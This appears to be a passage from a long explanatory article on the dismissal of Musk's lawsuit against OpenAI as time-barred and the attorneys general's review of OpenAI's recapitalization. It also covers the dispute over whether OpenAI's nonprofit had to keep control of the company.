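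How convincing this is depends on which promise OpenAI allegedly broke. If the promise was not to hand most of its value to investors, the 2023 deal was far worse than anything before it, and Musk could plausibly have learned of the breach only then. But Musk had alleged that OpenAI must stay open source and remain a nonprofit. Those terms are stricter, which makes a breach easier to prove but also means it happened earlier. He had good reason to suspect a breach when OpenAI announced the for-profit in 2019, and his own posts from 2020 suggest that he no longer considered OpenAI open.

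OpenAI had a milder version of this difficulty. It had to argue that Musk knew of his claims years ago while maintaining that he never had any, which Piedmont Exedra called "an interesting dance". The two positions are compatible, because Musk could have known all the facts behind his claims even if the claims were invalid.

In January, the judge had left the question of timing for trial because she found real disputes about when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the conduct he was suing over. OpenAI had argued then that the fraud and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late, but it had not made that argument against the charitable trust claim.

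### The trial and verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, on 24 or 25 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. They had survived summary judgment in January. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that the judge split the trial of the remaining claims into liability and remedies stages and limited the jury to an advisory role, meaning she could disregard its findings.

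The remedies stage could have changed OpenAI drastically. Musk wanted Altman, Brockman and Microsoft to give up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In an April filing that Law360 published, he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, unwind the for-profit conversion, and make OpenAI honor its "founding commitments" to safety and open research. Granting the last request would have done more to enforce the founding terms than anything else in the case.

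On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that they answered yes to the questions on whether the time limits barred the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. Under the verdict form, they then had to skip the remaining questions, so they did not decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

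Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as her own and dismissed the claims from the bench. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), and told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow.

The judge dismissed the claim against Microsoft at the same time. In January she had found enough evidence for a trial on whether Microsoft knew of a breach, including notes of a 2020 meeting at which its executives discussed "effectively owning" what she presumed was OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reported that the jury found for Microsoft on the time limits, but the jurors had skipped the questions about Microsoft.

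The verdict also does not identify the event that should have alerted Musk. The jurors may have thought he knew about the breach, or only that he would have discovered it by looking into what Altman sent him. Musk's testimony did not help him on whether he had looked carefully enough. Gerrit De Vynck, a Washington Post reporter interviewed in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, recalled him saying he had read only the first page of some documents.

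### The appeal

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but time limits exist partly for situations like this one, in which OpenAI had long since spent his donations and Microsoft had invested $13 billion. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and The Next Web (2026) reported on 15 June that his legal team had also said it would appeal. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), from July, describes a notice of appeal in a separate case brought by Musk's AI company.

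The advisory verdict would have "no standing" on appeal, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own finding that Musk sued too late, and would overturn her findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. Musk would probably do better to argue that she misstated the law on when the limitations period starts. By appealing, he would also risk losing his favorable ruling on standing, because OpenAI could defend the judgment by arguing that he had no right to sue.

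## Whether the charitable purpose required the nonprofit to keep control

Musk sued too late, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could still enforce the charitable purpose. They had a specific plan to examine after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable projects in fields "such as health care, education, and science".

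Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She disclosed the review in a brief to the court hearing Musk's case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also reviewed the plan. Neither version of the purpose clause mentions control of a subsidiary, so the question was whether the nonprofit could give up control and still pursue its purpose.

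### The critics' case

The open letter Not for Private Gain, sent in April 2025, makes the most careful argument for keeping control. Under the 2020 purpose clause, OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The letter argues that this requires influence over how AGI is built, and that the nonprofit already had more of this influence than it could ever buy back. Selling control, even at a fair price, would therefore leave the nonprofit less able to pursue its purpose. The letter compares the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

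They also doubted that OpenAI was offering the nonprofit anything in return for giving up control. The nonprofit would exchange its existing financial interest in the for-profit for shares of similar value, so most of the wealth OpenAI advertised already belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI planned to spend it on health care, education and science, which are worthy causes but not the purpose stated in the certificate.

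By approving the plan, the attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the business. The nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit and owed a duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. The directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no such duty, and only shareholders can sue over how they balance profit against the public benefit.

The signatories anticipated the objection that OpenAI had to restructure to compete. They argued that OpenAI's success would help humanity only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals, and that the main reason to expect this was the nonprofit control it wanted to remove. If the worry was that a Chinese company would build AGI first, they argued, OpenAI could help another American developer.

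This case is weaker if the nonprofit's control was already ineffective, as a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations argued in *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but it soon reinstated him under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, and directors who had opposed him resigned. The coalition concluded that the board could no longer protect its charitable assets, and asked Bonta to halt the restructuring and transfer the assets to independent nonprofits. Public Citizen likewise opposed leaving the money with the existing nonprofit, and noted that Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers.

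### How far *Oberly v. Kirby* reaches

The open letter's main legal claim is that the nonprofit lacks the power to give up control. The claim relies on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a dispute over a family foundation.

Fred M. Kirby set up the foundation in 1931 as a charitable corporation. By the 1980s his grandson, also called Fred, was running it and was chairman of Alleghany, a company whose stock made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law required the foundation to sell most of that stock by 1986, so in 1985 it traded its shares back to Alleghany for American Express shares, at market prices. The younger Fred and his three siblings, the foundation's only directors, all owned large amounts of Alleghany stock. The following year Fred used his power over the foundation's membership to replace his siblings on the board with his wife and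 children. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them and also challenged the trade.

They lost on every point. The court set out the "palpable and identifiable threat" test for acts beyond a charity's powers but found no such threat. The trade was fair, and the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under Fred. The court also said judges cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions made by charitable fiduciaries". It refused to apply the stricter law of trusts, which bars trustees from almost all deals in which they have a personal interest.

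*Oberly* therefore gives the critics a principle but no example of a transaction that violated it. The court looked for lost money or personal gain, which are easier to prove than a greater chance that AGI will go badly. OpenAI's directors could also have argued that trading control for capital was the kind of decision judges should leave to them.

The facts of *Oberly* help the critics more than its outcome does. The Kirby foundation existed to hold investments and give money to a very broad range of charitable causes, and American Express stock was as useful for that as Alleghany stock of similar value. The court relied on this in holding that the trade did not substantially affect the foundation's purpose and so was not a sale of substantially all its assets. OpenAI's nonprofit had a much narrower purpose, and controlling an AI company was its main way of pursuing it. A Delaware court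 could therefore have followed *Oberly* and still blocked the December 2024 plan. It would have had less reason to block a plan that left the nonprofit with real control.

### OpenAI's reply

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, but that the nonprofit would control it. The Delaware Department of Justice says this change of plan followed "engagement and prompting" by Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

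Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers argued to Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition was directed against a plan OpenAI had dropped. They said the mission of both organizations would stay the same, and the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change it or sell the company. The nonprofit alone, they said, would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason.

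The lawyers also explained why OpenAI needed a new structure. Training GPT-3 had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on restructuring. Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies without a charitable mission would develop AGI. This is a serious argument, because a purpose defined by an outcome gives directors a reason to care about more than their own control, and controlling a company that has fallen far behind would not do much for humanity.

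The need for capital explains why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares without caps on profit, but it does not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. The open letter made this point in April, and OpenAI largely conceded it in May when it kept the nonprofit in control while seeking the same kind of investment.

OpenAI denied that it had diverted charitable assets. When the nonprofit transferred assets to the for-profit in 2019, it received a stake that an independent valuation found to be worth as much as those assets. OpenAI also compared itself to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the view that a charity can own a business, which few of OpenAI's critics disputed, but it does not help determine how much control the charity needs.

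That became the main issue. In a follow-up letter that month, Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that a controlling shareholder has much less power than the nonprofit had. The nonprofit had managed the old for-profit, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. By default, a PBC's controlling shareholder can do little more than choose directors and vote on major transactions. The directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and if the nonprofit fired one for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty. The letter therefore asked the attorneys general to have the mission's priority written into the PBC's certificate.

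### The October 2025 terms

The attorneys general obtained part of this. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October. Jennings, who had hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis, issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalization, the same day.

Under the terms, the PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. The PBC's directors may balance that mission against profit on most matters, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. Any change to the PBC's mission or any sale of the company also requires the nonprofit's approval.

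The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the PBC to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds for release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's.

The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board can decide to give them up, although it must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The memorandum says only that the nonprofit's mission will remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", which does not rule out a later amendment. California must receive notice of a change to the PBC's mission, but the notice clause does not mention the nonprofit's certificate. Still, the two missions are supposed to match, so OpenAI would find it hard to change the nonprofit's without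 drawing attention.

Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission, but that the final version was "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. It described the safety committee's power over releases as the most important gain. The greatest loss in principle was the right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for the nonprofit.

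The statement gave several reasons why the nonprofit's control might be weaker than it looks. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The rule that only the mission counts does not explicitly cover some decisions where profit might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

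Money could also influence the nonprofit, which may need to slow the company down but now has a financial reason to want it to grow quickly. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and lost its right to all profits above the old caps. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

The attorneys general may nonetheless supervise OpenAI more closely than before. They could already investigate the nonprofit, but now they also have regular meetings with its directors and specific commitments to enforce.

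### The current purpose clause and the open-source promise

The memorandum refers to the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation" without quoting it. That mission is the 2020 purpose clause, which the *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes. The clause lets the nonprofit pursue its AGI purpose by "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". It adds that the corporation "may" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology, so it permits safety work. The corporation "will seek to distribute" the resulting technology for the public benefit "when applicable". The phrases "will seek to" and "when applicable" also qualified the 2015 open-source promise. Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission between the recapitalization and September 2026.

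Most participants in the reviews relied on this wording or something close to it. The open letter quoted the 2020 clause, and OpenAI's May letter quoted the OpenAI Charter. Jennings's office paraphrased the 2020 clause but dated that mission to 2015, as OpenAI (2025) had in court. None of them raised the open-source promise that was actually in the 2015 certificate, nor does the California memorandum mention it.

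In its petition, the coalition called the removal of the promise in 2020 "an illegal diversion" of charitable assets. Citing *Pacific Home*, it argued that OpenAI could not use donations from before the amendment, or products it had developed with them, for the new purpose. The argument has some force for early donations, but the coalition was less convincing on OpenAI's motives. It said that OpenAI had made the change to maximize profits, but acknowledged that there is "reason for concern about open source AI". OpenAI's reply to the petition did not address the subject.

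Relying on the 2015 clause would also have undercut the critics' claim that no price could replace control, which depends on the 2020 clause. The 2015 clause required the nonprofit to fund AI research, which it could do without controlling an AI company. It could even fund more research after selling the company for a high price. The December 2024 plan would still have been questionable, because OpenAI meant to spend the money on other causes, but OpenAI could have fixed that by promising to fund AI research.

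### What "no objection" decides

The California Attorney General agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was complete and nothing material changed. This decision is not a court ruling and does not establish that the transaction was lawful. The Attorney General reserved all rights, and the memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. It contains no finding on whether the charitable purpose required the nonprofit to keep control or whether the 2020 amendment was valid.

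Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). He was right that the deal did not end Musk's lawsuit.

In Delaware, though, the attorney general's inaction can have legal weight. *Oberly* says that an attorney general who does not challenge a transaction in which a charity's directors have a personal interest "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries". That ratification would make it harder for anyone else to challenge the recapitalization as unfair to the nonprofit. It is less clear that an attorney general can ratify an act that exceeds a charity's powers. The passage also would not excuse OpenAI from keeping the commitments it made in return for the attorney general's inaction.

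Jennings made continued nonprofit control a condition of not objecting, and both offices had pressed OpenAI to drop its first plan. They probably believed they had a good case against it. But they settled the matter by negotiation, so no court has decided how much control the charitable purpose requires.

### Compliance since the recapitalization

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. OpenAI has not published details of when or why the committee intervened.

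Not for Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026 and was more worried about the nonprofit's capacity than about open violations. The nonprofit had no chief executive and no public sign of any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which is hard to reconcile with the committee's role. OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident in July 2026 that tested this oversight, but it has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs.

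Two commitments were due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI was to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and the PBC was to publish its first annual public report on its progress toward the mission. When the review appeared, OpenAI had not named the director or published the report. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. The review came out before the deadlines, so it does not show whether OpenAI met them.

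OpenAI was also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The review asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's right to appoint directors and the safety committee's powers would continue after the sale. If the sale required any material reduction in the rights attached to the Class N shares, the nonprofit would have to notify California at least 21 days before agreeing to it.
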